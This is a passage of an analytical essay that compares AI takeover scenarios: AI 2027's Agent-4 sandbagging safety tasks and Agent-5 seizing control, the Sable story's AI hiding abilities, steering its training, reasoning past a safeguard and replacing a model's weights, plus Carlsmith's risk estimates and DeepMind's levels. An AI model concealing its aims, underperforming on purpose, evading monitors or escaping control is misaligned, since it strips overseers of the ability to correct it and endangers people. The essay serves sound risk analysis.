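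Agent-4's capability level isn't enough for its sabotage to succeed either. Agent-3, which helps monitor its successor, finds that copies of Agent-4 do better on some safety tasks when random noise is added to them, as though Agent-4 had been putting some of its ability into doing badly. Worried researchers argue for shutting Agent-4 off, but a committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using it. In the story's other ending, the company slows down and switches to a safer design, and the same Agent-4 never takes over.

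Even Agent-5 doesn't move against people immediately, because in December 2027 people could probably still "pull the plug". According to Lifland, the AIs spend the next years building robots and industry, make sure they can survive without human help, and then kill almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. The last step therefore requires factories as well as superintelligence. A lower capability level might be enough if people kept handing over control, or if there were enough AIs, as Karnofsky argued about human-level AI.

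### Superintelligence from the start

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that building superintelligence with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth. *Book Review* quotes their definition of superintelligence as AI that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task". The same passage describes the AI they worry about as smarter than humanity collectively, which is a much higher bar.

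The argument that such an AI would win needs something closer to the higher bar. On the book's website, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* compares a superintelligence to the chess program Stockfish. You can't predict Stockfish's moves, but you can predict that it will beat you because it is so much better than any person. By the standard formula for chess ratings, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should get 99 percent of the points, but one rated 100 points above should get only 64 percent. If an AI were only slightly better than people, the analogy would give little confidence about who would win. People would also start with an advantage that neither player has in chess, since they would control the power supply.

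The book also tells a story about an AI called Sable, which a fictional company, Galvanic, runs on 200,000 chips. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes several of the steps. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but holds back because a proof would attract attention. It solves other problems in a way that steers its own training. One of Galvanic's safeguards fails because Sable's thoughts have drifted into a kind of language the safeguard wasn't built for. Later, copies of Sable break into Galvanic and replace a smaller model's weights with ones Sable prefers.

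None of these steps obviously requires an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. AI in Context made a video of the story in which the AI is more like current models. It reasons in words and runs as many separate copies. AI in Context concluded that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough. This is a storyteller's untested judgment, but it suggests that superintelligence matters mostly for the last step.

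Critics such as the philosopher William MacAskill object that Sable seems to gain its dangerous abilities suddenly, although AI progress has been gradual. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* replies that gradual growth in general intelligence can still produce a sudden change in what an AI can accomplish. In the notation used earlier, a plan becomes possible when the last cᵢ reaches its rᵢ, so it can go from impossible to possible in one step even if every ability rises smoothly. But evaluators could still anticipate the change by seeing the abilities approach their thresholds.

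Lawfare considers the book's central thesis unproven, partly because the book leaves open whether a misaligned AI would win and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Starting from superintelligence makes it easier to argue that the AI would win, but leaves out the earlier period, when weaker AIs might cause harm or help people prepare.

### Why the risk estimates don't compare

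In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later he raised it to more than 10 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares seem close to certain of catastrophe. Much of this difference is real disagreement, since Carlsmith thinks people might well contain AIs that seek power, but they are also estimating different things.

Carlsmith's original 5 percent estimate includes the chance that nobody will be able to build the dangerous systems by 2070. He put the chance that people could build them by then at 65 percent, so his estimate implies a risk of about 8 percent if they can (0.05 / 0.65). Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about what happens once someone has built a superintelligence, a much more capable system than Carlsmith requires. Someone could accept both that claim and Carlsmith's estimate if they think there is at most a 5 percent chance that superintelligence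 will be built with current methods by 2070.

*AI 2027* has no comparable figure. Lifland says its authors tried to make the main events as likely as possible, but that any specific detail is improbable. He recalls giving the AIs' particular goals in the story perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance. Shah and colleagues describe which risks their plan covers but don't estimate how likely a catastrophe is at Level 4, so averaging the four views would be meaningless.

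### Translating between them

The table shows the level each account assumes for each step of the four-step example. A dash means the account doesn't connect a level to that step.

| Step | Shah and colleagues | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo and colleagues | Yudkowsky and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceal | More capable than its overseers | Planning and strategic awareness | Agent-3 for hiding failures, Agent-4 for hiding aims | Able to hide results and reason in ways that safeguards miss |
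| Sabotage | Able to do the AI research that people do | – | Agent-4: better than any human at AI research | Able to steer its own training and break into its developer's systems |
| Spread | – | Able to get past the defenses of its time, or to buy or rent computers | Agent-2: close to top experts at research engineering | Able to copy itself out of the company |
| Prevail | – | Better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power, and strong enough for the opposition it meets | Agent-5, with robots and industry | Superintelligence |

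Agent-4 fits Google DeepMind's levels fairly well, probably near Level 4 overall. It is superhuman at AI research, and a newspaper article in the story cites evaluations showing that it could also automate most white-collar jobs. The safety plan's reference level therefore roughly covers the AI that commits the sabotage in *AI 2027*. But Agent-5 arrives two months later, and the plan leaves the novel risks of such a system to future work. A company using the plan on the scenario's timeline would have to extend it before Agent-4 finished designing Agent-5.

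The concealment row is harder to translate. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) pairs Carlsmith's strategic awareness with situational awareness, which it describes as an AI knowing that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. The two are related, and a capable AI would probably have both, but evidence of one is only weak evidence of the other. An AI could understand why more computing power would help it but be unable to tell a test from real use, so it would have a motive to conceal its aim without knowing when to do so. Another AI might recognize every test but not understand how power would be useful.

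Two accounts can give the same speedup for AI progress without describing the same capabilities. In AI 2027, Agent-3 makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve four times as fast, which Kokotajlo and colleagues convert to roughly double the overall rate of AI progress. METR estimated that the rate of progress at Anthropic had also about doubled by October 2026. That estimate doesn't show that Anthropic had an equivalent of Agent-3, a superhuman coder running as 200,000 copies. METR compared Anthropic with a period when AI was already helping, while AI 2027 compares OpenBrain with research done without AI. A company can also double its speed with a different mix of skills and computing power.

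Carlsmith's entry in the last row has no fixed equivalent on the other scales, because the capability it requires depends on how strong the opposition is. An AI that could have defeated the defenses of 2021 might fail against those of 2027.
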